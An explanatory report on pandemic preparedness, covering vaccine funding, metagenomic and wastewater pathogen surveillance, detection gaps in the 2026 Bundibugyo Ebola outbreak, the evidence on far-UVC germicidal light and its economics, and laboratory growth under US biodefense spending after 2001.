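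CEPI's spending gives a rough idea of what earlier preparation would have cost. It committed $8.6 million to Oxford and the Serum Institute for early development, and up to $58.5 million to Moderna for research, trials and manufacturing, according to Daba Finance's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). Either sum is small compared with the damage of a large outbreak, but nobody knew in 2025 that Bundibugyo would be the virus to prepare for. Preparing fifty candidates at those prices would cost between $430 million and $2.9 billion, and most of them might never be needed.

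### When the vaccine already exists

Mpox, a relative of smallpox, shows how much can go wrong after a vaccine is developed. The United States approved a vaccine against mpox in 2019, and rich countries used it widely when the disease spread through Europe and the Americas in 2022. The DRC, where mpox had been present for decades, had a major epidemic in 2023 but no vaccination campaign. The WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August 2024. The first large delivery of vaccine reached Kinshasa three weeks later, and vaccination began on 5 October.

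That was day 52 by the mission's clock, within the 100-day target, but the vaccine had existed for five years, and the epidemic had been growing for more than a year before the declaration. Waiting for regulatory approval, a lack of money and richer countries' reluctance to share doses all delayed delivery, and a faster vaccine platform would not have solved any of these problems. Doctors Without Borders has already asked that any Bundibugyo vaccine that proves effective be affordable and available in sufficient quantities.

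### Paying for readiness between outbreaks

The mission depends on governments continuing to spend when there is no emergency. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at BARDA, its agency for emergency medicines. These included contracts already under way, such as one with Emory University, and proposals that BARDA had not yet funded. The department let some projects in their final stages continue, but said it would start no new ones.

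The department's main reason was that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, also argued that a single mutation can make such a vaccine ineffective, and that vaccination can encourage new mutations and prolong a pandemic. He wanted to move the money to vaccines he considered safer and more effective against a changing virus. Earlier that year, the department had announced a large program for vaccines made from chemically killed whole viruses.

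Vaccine scientists replied that mRNA vaccines had continued to prevent severe illness and death after their protection against infection faded. They added that viruses mutate as they spread, whatever kind of vaccine is used, and that manufacturers can update an mRNA vaccine faster than most others. Kennedy's department was right that protection against infection fades, which is a good reason to look for better COVID-19 and influenza vaccines. But it is a weak reason to give up a fast method before the next emergency, when the alternative may be to have no vaccine for months. The fading protection also has little bearing on Ebola, which spreads through contact with body fluids.

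In May 2025 the US health department separately canceled awards to Moderna, worth about $766 million, for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza strains with pandemic potential. CEPI replaced a small part of this money that December, when it agreed to pay up to $54.3 million, about 7 percent of the canceled sum, for a late-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine. The canceled awards covered more work than this trial.

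CEPI has trouble raising money too. It asked for $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 program, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its March 2022 fundraising conference and some more later. Its next five-year strategy, starting in 2027, continues the work on prototype vaccines, platforms and response networks. The United States still supports some of CEPI's work. The State Department helps fund the Bundibugyo program, through which CEPI is paying for Moderna's mRNA vaccine.

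## Can surveillance for any pathogen give earlier warning?

Surveillance for any pathogen can probably give earlier warning of an outbreak, although no routine program has clearly detected a new epidemic virus before doctors noticed patients. The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how much time earlier detection could gain. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, but the WHO later concluded that the virus had been spreading since February. The 100-day timeline for a vaccine therefore started about three months after the virus began to spread.

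### Targeted tests and metagenomic sequencing

Most virus tests use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough for a machine to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but someone has to decide in advance which virus to look for. If the patient has a different virus, even a close relative of the intended one, the result can be negative.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids that choice. As Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, a laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads their sequences. Software compares these sequences with the genomes of known organisms, and researchers can study any that don't match. The Center for Health Security's *Genomic surveillance* (2026) notes that this has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, though the cost has fallen. In practice the machine reads only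 a fraction of the fragments, so it can miss a rare virus that PCR would find.

Hybrid capture is a compromise between the two. The laboratory adds probes that stick to genetic material from a list of viruses, then sequences what the probes pull out. This makes viruses on the list much easier to detect, and may do the same for new viruses that closely resemble them. It could still miss a virus unlike any on the list, and an attacker who knew the list could choose something outside it.

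### From a sample to an alarm

The Nucleic Acid Observatory has published unusually detailed accounts of how such a system works. It began as a project at MIT and is now part of the nonprofit SecureBio, under the name SecureBio Detection. With several university laboratories, it runs CASPER, a network that sequences sewage from US cities.

Sewage is convenient because one sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. But rainwater and sewer microbes dilute the human viruses, and respiratory viruses are especially scarce. Waste from aircraft toilets looks more promising. In an early comparison, SecureBio (2026) found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in aircraft waste than in city sewage. Aircraft waste also shows which pathogens travelers are carrying.

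A nasal swab samples only one person, but a respiratory virus makes up a far larger share of the material on a swab than in sewage. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Evaluating biosurveillance approaches* suggests that pooling many swabs could be more sensitive than sampling sewage for the same money. The difficulty is that the pool must include someone who is infected at the time. The Observatory's Boston program had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

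Airports can also sample the air. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza in air samples rose and fell with influenza in travelers' nasal swabs. It found no significant relationship for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, perhaps because 98 percent of the air samples contained it, leaving little variation to compare.

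After sequencing, software looks for reads that match known dangerous viruses. It also looks for signs of engineering, such as a read that matches a virus at one end and something unrelated at the other. Neither check would reveal a wholly unfamiliar virus, so researchers are developing a search for sequences that become exponentially more common from week to week, as an epidemic virus should. The Observatory had hoped to use one version of this search routinely by the end of March 2025, but according to *Nucleic Acid Observatory updates April 2025* (2025), its software first had to get better at handling rare and ambiguous sequences.

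Someone then has to decide which flagged reads matter. SecureBio now uses general-purpose AI models to settle the clear cases, which has reduced human reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

### How many people are infected before the alarm?

The expected number of reads from a virus is proportional to both the total number of reads and the number of people recently infected. If infections double, a laboratory can expect twice as many viral reads from the same amount of sequencing.

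In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the share of sequencing reads from sewage that came from each of several viruses. They combined sewage data from earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each infection. In data from Northern California, SARS-CoV-2 made up about 24 of every 100 million reads when 1 percent of the population caught it in a week.

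Suppose a city of one million people sequences 430 million reads a week, and infections with a similar virus double weekly. In the week when 0.5 percent of residents catch it, about 12 in every 100 million reads come from the virus, or about 52 reads in total. The previous week's sample had about 26, the one before that 13, and so on, so the running total is just over 100. If the program needs 100 reads to raise an alarm, it can raise one that week. By then about 1 percent of the city, or 10,000 people, have caught the virus.

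To raise the alarm after 100 infections, or 0.01 percent of the city, the program would need a hundred times as many reads. The cost would rise only about fourteenfold, from $144,000 to $1.98 million a year, because some laboratory costs are fixed and large sequencing runs are cheaper per read. But the estimates vary greatly between studies.

| Origin of the sewage data | Weekly reads needed to detect at 1 percent infected | Yearly cost for one site at 1 percent | Yearly cost for one site at 0.01 percent |
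|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | More than $1 billion |

Grimm and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in sewers and laboratory methods, and to other factors they could not separate. CASPER typically sequences about a billion pairs of reads per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. A program sequencing a billion reads a week would detect the virus after about 0.4 percent of people had caught it if its samples resembled Northern California's, and after 1.7 percent if they resembled Southern California's. With samples like Ohio's, it would not collect 100 reads of the virus even if everyone in the city caught it once.

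Hybrid capture greatly reduces these costs for the viruses it targets. Using a panel of about 40 respiratory viruses, the yearly cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01 percent fell to $69,100 with the Northern California data and $287,000 with the Southern California data. For norovirus, a stomach virus that people shed in large amounts, even untargeted sequencing cost less than $150,000 a year with either dataset.

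Variation between samples and laboratory delays make real systems less sensitive than these calculations suggest. Viral reads vary randomly, and Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, calculates that a program needs 1.5 to 3 times more sequencing to have a 95 percent chance of meeting its target. In March 2026 CASPER set its own speed record by reporting a measles detection seven days after sample collection. If infections double weekly, 10,000 infections at the time of sampling become 20,000 by the time such a result arrives. The program could compensate by doubling its sequencing, but each further week of delay would double the amount needed again.

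By the same arithmetic, early warning is very valuable if someone uses the extra time. When cases double weekly, three weeks' warning lets the response start with one-eighth as many cases (½ × ½ × ½), or 2,500 people infected instead of 20,000. If cases double every two weeks, it starts with about a third as many.

### What wastewater programs have found

Researchers first identified poliovirus in sewage in 1939, and polio is still the best example of a warning that led to action. In 2013 Israel's monitoring program found the virus in sewage from the town of Rahat. A mass vaccination campaign followed, and no child was paralyzed. When polio reappeared in New York State in 2022, sewage testing showed how far it had spread, which would otherwise have been very hard to determine because most infected people have no symptoms. David Larsen, an epidemiologist who works with the state, makes this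 point in The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

Sewage testing has also detected new SARS-CoV-2 variants early. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, told The Sick Times that researchers had found the variant BA.3.2 in sewage from about 20 states by the time anyone found it in a US patient. The number of US sites testing sewage for H5 influenza, the subtype that includes the bird flu that spread among dairy cattle, grew from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024. A positive H5 result is harder to interpret because the virus may have come from an animal.

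These programs tested for known viruses, mostly with targeted methods. Untargeted sequencing has a shorter record. CASPER first detected measles from a single case in an area with more than a million people, and had detected it 21 more times by March 2026. That is far better than the calculations for SARS-CoV-2 would suggest, but SecureBio cautions that it doesn't know how many measles cases the network missed.

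### Scale and funding in 2026

The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in 2020, relies mainly on PCR. It had 1,871 sites in 2024 and covered about 45 percent of the population (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System*). By June 2026 it had about 1,300 sites, covering 144 million people. Different ways of counting may explain some of the drop.

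Most of the money came from emergency COVID-19 funding. The federal government spent more than $500 million on the system between 2021 and 2024. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that a new budget law seemed to have averted a funding crisis. But in June the system still had no dedicated budget line, and scientific and health organizations were asking Congress for at least $120 million for the 2027 budget year. Several states had enough money to continue until at least July 2027.

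*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. If the chance of such a pandemic were 2 percent a year, the expected benefit would be about $30 per person annually, whereas the $120 million comes to about 35 cents per American. Even if the estimate were many times too high, the system would be worth its cost, provided that governments responded to the warnings.

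Metagenomic programs are much smaller. By the end of 2025, CASPER had sampled 27 sites in nine states, and those sites serve 13 million people. Lungfish (2026), a partner network based in Wisconsin, sequences sewage every week from 30 sites in 11 states. SecureBio is still raising money to cut its reporting time to five days and eventually to three. Grimm has proposed a federal metagenomic system that would cost up to $100 million a year and could use samples the government already collects from travelers, sewage and patients.

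The UK Health Security Agency has a project to detect pathogens in wastewater, funded by the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*. Switzerland monitors sewage from ten treatment plants, which serve 22 percent of its population, but only for selected viruses. Tanja Stadler's group at ETH Zurich is developing tools to identify every virus in a sample, and she expects this work to take two to six years if funding holds.

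Sweden has chosen a cheaper approach. It tests for selected viruses in sewage from about 43 percent of its population, and since 2023 its public health agency has also stored samples so scientists can later search them for newly discovered threats. Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige* reports that monitoring will become a legal duty by 31 July 2027 and is expected to cost the state four to five million kronor a year (less than half a krona per resident). The stored samples can show where a virus was spreading before its discovery, but only after someone else has discovered it.

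### Why Bundibugyo spread for three months

In the DRC, the tests closest to patients could not detect Bundibugyo virus, the cause of the 2026 outbreak. The Ebola test used most widely in earlier outbreaks runs on the GeneXpert machine and detects only Zaire ebolavirus. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) reports that samples from Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, tested negative on GeneXpert. A laboratory then found the infection with a broader PCR test for filoviruses, the family that includes all the Ebola viruses.

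Sequencing confirmed that the virus was Bundibugyo. Laboratories in the DRC and Uganda produced nearly complete genomes within hours to days of confirmation, as Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to initial genomes of the Bundibugyo virus*. Differences between the genomes later helped the WHO date the start of the outbreak to February. Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026).

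The necessary technology therefore existed. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo since 2007, and a broad PCR test could find it without metagenomic sequencing. Part of the problem was where tests were available. GeneXpert is a closed system, so only its manufacturer can supply tests for it, and the manufacturer had none for Bundibugyo. Broader tests needed a well-equipped laboratory, trained staff and a way to transport dangerous samples. MSF Access blames this weak laboratory network and research funding that rises during outbreaks and falls afterward, rather than any single missing tool.

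Follow-up was probably just as important. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four reports of suspected hemorrhagic fever in the DRC, Burundi and South Sudan in March and April. Investigators went out each time, but initial tests were negative or unresolved, and nobody publicly reported a cause. Burundi had 35 cases and five deaths. Laboratories there tested for the major filoviruses and more than 200 other pathogens without finding the cause, and metagenomic sequencing was still pending.

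Nobody has shown that any of these four clusters was Bundibugyo, and the negative filovirus tests make it less likely in Burundi. The clusters still point to a gap in testing, because a negative Ebola test does not explain why a patient is bleeding or has died. A simple rule could require laboratories to send negative samples from such patients for broader PCR and then metagenomic sequencing. The CDC already works with commercial laboratories to analyze American patients' samples that test negative for known pathogens. A similar arrangement in the eastern DRC would probably have helped more than sewage sampling, which works best where most people are connected to sewers. The arrangement would not have helped patients whose doctors diagnosed malaria and sent no sample.

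Earlier detection might have made a large difference. Between late July and early September, confirmed cases doubled about once a month. If the virus spread at a similar rate in the spring, the response could have begun with about a quarter as many infections had the virus been found two months sooner. This is a rough guess because confirmed cases also depend on the amount of testing.

### False alarms, privacy and warnings nobody acts on

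A system that searches for anything unusual will often find something harmless. During the 2026 World Cup, the company Biobot and researchers at Baylor College of Medicine monitored sewage at 14 US sites serving about 14 million people, using hybrid capture to test for more than 3,000 viruses. They found no Ebola, but they repeatedly found rubella at one site. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that the amount stayed flat and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The likely source was a nearby facility that makes rubella products, though Biobot had no validated PCR test for rubella in sewage to confirm this.

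CASPER has had similar surprises. A junction between cytomegalovirus and synthetic genetic material looked like possible engineering, but *Nucleic Acid Observatory updates April 2025* attributes it to waste from vaccine research. These detections were technically correct, and they suggest that the methods could notice a virus from a laboratory, but they take up experts' time. If 30 sites sample weekly and one sample in a hundred sets off a false alarm, the network will have about 156 false alarms in a decade. If one real new pathogen appears in that time, health officials will have to distinguish it from those false alarms.

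Sewage sampling offers more privacy than testing individuals because it mixes material from many people, but researchers in Cook County, Illinois, linked a measles sequence in sewage to a single patient. Metagenomic sequencing also picks up human DNA, which laboratories can remove before they publish their data. *Strategies for effective pathogen agnostic biosurveillance* lists better privacy protection among the problems that still need work. The privacy risk is greatest when a sample covers a small group, such as the passengers on one aircraft.

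A correct warning may achieve little if nobody knows how to respond to it. The Center for Health Security (2026) asks who should decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is contamination or the start of a pandemic, what evidence should trigger a response, and who has the authority to order one. During the World Cup, Biobot reported worrying detections to its partners in less than 12 hours on average, but health departments asked how far they could trust a result based on very little virus, and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Officials could settle some of these questions beforehand. For example, they could agree that a second positive sample leads to a targeted test, and that a positive targeted test leads to a search for patients in local hospitals.

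## Why has germicidal far-UVC light spread so slowly?

Far-UVC light has spread slowly mainly because building owners would have to pay for lamps that mostly benefit other people, and because no randomized trial has yet shown that the lamps prevent infections. Far-UVC, which is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nanometers, inactivates airborne microbes in occupied rooms without anyone having to identify them first. Lamps that are already installed could therefore slow an outbreak before a vaccine is ready.

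### Why 222 nanometers is safer than 254

Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at about 254 nanometers. This light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, but it also reaches living cells in the skin and eyes and can cause painful reactions like sunburn. Most far-UVC lamps use krypton and chlorine and emit mainly at 222 nanometers, with a filter to remove longer wavelengths. Proteins absorb 222-nanometer light so strongly that it travels less than a few micrometers into living tissue. The dead outer layer of the skin and the tear film on the eye therefore absorb it before it reaches living cells (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020, *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*). Viruses and most bacteria are small enough for the light to pass through them.

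The advantage of far-UVC over the older 254-nanometer germicidal light is that people can stay in the beam. It is not a stronger germicide, since *Far-UVC light* reports that a dose of 1.6 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²) inactivated 95 percent of airborne influenza virus, compared with 1.1 mJ/cm² for the older light in a similar experiment.

### Earlier lamps in schools and tuberculosis wards

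Engineers long ago found a way to use 254-nanometer light around people by shining it across the room above their heads and letting air currents carry microbes into it. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1942 study in which measles and mumps spread less among children in classrooms with such lamps. In a much later experiment, 35 percent of guinea pigs exposed to air from tuberculosis patients became infected without the lamps, compared with 9.5 percent with them.

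Upper-room light nevertheless fell out of favor. Later school trials were disappointing, perhaps because children also caught measles outside the classroom. Clean air seemed less urgent once doctors could treat tuberculosis with antibiotics, from the late 1940s, and prevent measles with a vaccine, from 1963. Badly installed lamps also injured people's eyes and skin, and Eadie and colleagues note that such accidents still discourage buyers.

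### From dose to air changes

The share of microbes that survive a dose of germicidal light falls exponentially:

surviving fraction = e^(−kD)

Here D is the dose in mJ/cm², and k measures how sensitive the microbe is. Buonanno and colleagues estimated k at 4.1 for 229E, a human coronavirus that causes colds. A dose of 1 mJ/cm² therefore leaves e^(−4.1), or about 1.7 percent, of the virus infectious. The strictest widely used exposure limit is 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours, or about 2.9 mJ/cm² an hour. At that rate the air receives 1 mJ/cm² in 21 minutes. After another 21 minutes, about 0.03 percent of the original virus would still be infectious.

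In a real room an infected person keeps adding virus, so engineers compare devices by equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides ten if it lowers the concentration of live microbes as much as supplying ten roomfuls of clean air an hour would, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025). In a well-mixed room, germicidal light provides a number of equivalent air changes equal to k multiplied by the hourly dose. If all the air received 2.9 mJ/cm² an hour, the number for 229E would be about 12. The CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour, according to *Exploring Far-UVC* (Benzo, 2025).

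Each extra air change brings a smaller benefit. If a room has three air changes from ventilation and lamps add three more, the concentration of virus falls by half. Another six would halve it again.

### Tests in rooms

Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC in a sealed chamber at the University of Leeds, about the size of a small office (32 cubic meters). They continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium harder to inactivate with far-UVC than influenza or human coronaviruses. The ventilation supplied three air changes an hour. They sampled the air for 50 minutes with the lamps off, then 50 minutes with them on. The table gives the results with five ceiling lamps at three brightness settings. The first figure in the last column is calculated from the measured reduction.

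| Setting | Highest eight-hour dose at head height (mJ/cm²) | Average eight-hour dose at head height (mJ/cm²) | Fall in live bacteria | Equivalent air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.65 | 0.41 | 28.7% | About 1 |
| Medium | 26.5 | 4.1 | 92.0% | 35 |
| High | 415 | 78 | 98.4% | 184 |

A portable air cleaner would provide roughly 6 to 15 air changes an hour in the same chamber. The medium setting is a better guide to ordinary use than the figure of 184 that advocates often quote. The high setting stayed within the US exposure limit for skin but exceeded the limit for eyes at its brightest spot.

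*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) tested far-UVC in a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. Used bedding there releases a mouse virus into the air that is harmless to people. The researchers ran four ceiling lamps every other week for four months, and found 99.8 percent less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on. After allowing for poor air mixing in the room, they estimated that this was equivalent to 1,480 or 2,960 air changes an hour, with a lower bound of 200. A simple calculation that ignores the poor mixing gives 14,800.

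The room results are much better than laboratory measurements of k predict. If those measurements were right, the lamps at Leeds would have had to supply at least 15 times as much light on average as they did to produce the 184 air changes. Laboratory tests may underestimate k because air tumbles more in a real room, but nobody has settled the question, so engineers cannot be sure how many lamps a room needs.

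Far-UVC may also have little advantage over the older lamps. *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology versus far UV-C light* compares an upper-room device with two far-UVC devices in a small room with about six air changes an hour. All three reduced an airborne test virus by similar amounts and did better than a portable filter.

### Trials in care homes

Removing 98 percent of the microbes from a room's air prevents fewer than 98 percent of infections, because people also catch diseases elsewhere. If 40 percent of a care home's infections happened in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevented three-quarters of those, total infections would fall by 30 percent. Light also has little time to act when two people talk face to face. If infected breath takes ten seconds to reach the other person, light at the strictest exposure limit would inactivate only about 3 percent of the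 229E virus in it, assuming the laboratory value of k.

The best completed trial, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), tested conventional germicidal ultraviolet devices, not far-UVC. The researchers fitted the devices in corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two matched zones and chose at random which would have its devices switched on first. After six weeks and a two-week break, the zones swapped. The trial ran for 110 weeks.

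Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The main analysis estimated a reduction of 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 23 percent fewer infections to 9 percent more. A second analysis, of the running total of infections, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) emphasize that result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*. The main analysis deserves more weight because the researchers added the second after the trial had run longer than planned.

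The result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 50 percent reduction. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would take at least 25 times as much data, because the amount needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect. Residents and staff could also move freely between zones, which would have hidden some of any benefit.

A Danish trial did use far-UVC, but it was not randomized. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in bedrooms too. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections than the ordinary homes. The home that also had them in bedrooms had only 31 percent fewer,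 and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out an increase.

The 88 percent figure is probably far too high. It rests on a single home, where staff cleaned the common rooms every day, while staff in half of the ordinary homes cleaned them weekly. The home with additional lamps in its bedrooms did worse, though it should have done at least as well if the light caused the difference. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a resident's own bacteria. One of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

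They knew of only one randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes, which was still under way in Nova Scotia when they published in June 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out its protocol. According to a trial registry entry on Veeva, the trial assigns groups of 18 to 36 residents to either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking placebo lights in their common areas. The placebo lights are an important improvement on the Australian trial, in which staff and residents knew when the devices were on.

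### Exposure limits and ozone

Safety bodies disagree about how much far-UVC exposure is safe. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection sets a limit of 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours at 222 nanometers. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists recommends limits of 160 mJ/cm² for the eyes and about 480 mJ/cm² for the skin. Installers following the American eye limit can therefore use about seven times as much light as those following the international limit.

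Short-term safety studies are mostly reassuring. *Ocular safety of 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐c full‐room germicidal irradiation* reports that in rats, far-UVC reaches only the outermost cells of the cornea, which the eye sheds within a day or two. But *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* reports signs of broken DNA in lung cells and windpipe tissue, even at 5 mJ/cm². This shows that far-UVC can damage unshielded living cells, but ceiling lamps don't shine into the lungs, so it is a stronger warning against using the light inside the airways than against using it in rooms. Lamps that run every day for decades also need better evidence of long-term safety than lamps that run only in an emergency.

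Ozone is a more immediate concern. Light with a wavelength below 242 nanometers splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with scented products to make fine particles. Conventional 254-nanometer light does not split oxygen.

Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured ozone in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. Four lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. With one lamp, the number the manufacturer recommends for a room of that size, the team reported no significant change, although their averages show ozone rising by nearly 3 parts per billion relative to a lounge next door. Better ventilation disperses ozone, so it builds up most in stuffy rooms, which would also gain most from far-UVC.

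### Who would pay for the lamps?

In 2020 Buonanno and colleagues described far-UVC lamps as inexpensive, but a building may need many of them. The Danish home with lamps only in common rooms needed 30 lamps for 76 residents, and the other home needed 96 for 89. At an assumed $1,000 per installed lamp, the lamps would cost about $400 per resident in the first home and $1,100 in the second, before electricity and replacements.

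A building's owner would pay the full cost of far-UVC lamps but receive only part of the benefit. If lamps in an office prevent one worker from catching influenza, they also protect the worker's family and the people on the bus home, who don't pay the landlord. Tenants also can't see whether the air is cleaner, so the owner may struggle to charge more rent for it.

Regulation could create demand, but no general US standard requires far-UVC. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) lists germicidal ultraviolet light as one option alongside filtration. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society that writes many ventilation standards, published targets for reducing airborne infection. The targets are voluntary unless a government adopts them, and building owners can meet them with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light.

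Buyers also have trouble judging the products. Two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, divide responsibility for devices that disinfect rooms. A panel that discussed this division, covered in *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026), advised hospitals to check a device's regulatory status themselves rather than rely on the seller's presentation.

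Better trials would help, but they are expensive and have attracted little money. Research Nova Scotia (2023) announced an additional $1.1 million for the Canadian trial, a small fraction of what CEPI promised for the late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Lamp makers have some reason to pay for research, but a convincing result would help their competitors just as much.

Advocates such as Kleinwaks and Elabd (2026, *The death rays that guard life, Out Loud*) compare disinfecting air to disinfecting drinking water. The comparison is a good argument for public investment, since clean water also protects people who didn't pay for it, but it does not show that far-UVC is the best way to clean air. Lerner and colleagues consider far-UVC promising, but for now they recommend upper-room ultraviolet light and portable air cleaners where people spend much of their day.

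Doubts about far-UVC explain only part of its slow spread. Upper-room UV lamps have been available for more than eighty years and don't create the same ozone problem, yet most schools and offices don't have them either. Even with stronger evidence for far-UVC, many building owners probably wouldn't buy it unless a rule required it or someone else paid, for example if the government promised to buy the lamps.

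Far-UVC also gives attackers almost no help. Developing the lamps does not require research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and an attacker learns little from seeing them in a school or station. Because the lamps work against many microbes, installing them doesn't reveal which ones a government fears most. Far-UVC is one of the least deployed technologies among these cases, although it is probably the most purely defensive.

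## Did the US biodefense expansion after 2001 reduce risk?

The US biodefense expansion after 2001 produced medicines, tests and laboratories that later helped against natural outbreaks, but nobody can show that it lowered the overall risk from dangerous pathogens. It began after someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations in September and October 2001. The spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist in the Army's biodefense program as the sole culprit.

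Developing a vaccine or a test for anthrax usually requires working with anthrax, so the staff and laboratories that biodefense depends on can also be a source of danger. Installing a far-UVC lamp doesn't carry this risk, because nobody has to handle a dangerous pathogen to do it.

### Money and laboratories

Shortly before the anthrax letters, the US health department, HHS, expected to spend $297 million on countering bioterrorism in the 2001 budget year and proposed spending 18 percent more the next year. By one count, civilian biodefense spending across the government then rose from about $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005.

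Federal biodefense funding stayed high for years. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the total at $78.8 billion from 2001 through the 2014 budget request, excluding programs that served only soldiers. Only $13.9 billion (18 percent) was for programs solely for biodefense, such as research on anthrax vaccines. The rest was for programs that also had other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infection.

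More recent totals cover "health security", a wider category that includes nuclear and chemical threats. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated $12.9 billion for 2017, with about 13 percent going to programs against bioterrorism. *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018) put the request for 2019 at $13.6 billion, a cut of 4 percent. The government kept no official total, so these figures depend on what the analysts chose to include.

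The money also paid for high-containment laboratories, which operate at biosafety level 3 or 4. Level 3 is for pathogens that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, such as the anthrax bacterium in higher-risk experiments. Level 4 is for exotic pathogens such as Ebola virus. The best account of the laboratories' growth is *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report drew on the records of the select agent program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run the program, and the table covers the CDC's part.

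| CDC's part of the select agent program | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | +61% |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | +228% |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 | +24% |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million | −15% |

The number of laboratories probably overstates the growth, because an organization could count a suite of rooms as one laboratory or as several. The number of people approved for access rose by only a quarter. Neither figure has a reliable baseline from before the anthrax letters, since organizations did not have to register fully until November 2003. The oversight figures are clearer, and show that each inspector had about 17 level 3 laboratories to cover in 2004 and 49 in 2008.

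Level 4 laboratories are easier to count because they are expensive. The United States had five before the attacks and seven in operation by June 2009. Projects then under way would have brought the total to 13.

Part of the expansion has since reversed. In early 2009 the CDC and the Department of Agriculture had together approved about 14,500 people. For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 8,902 people with active security assessments at 230 registered organizations. About 177 of those organizations had level 3 laboratories, compared with 279 in 2008. Changes to the list of regulated pathogens may explain some of the fall.

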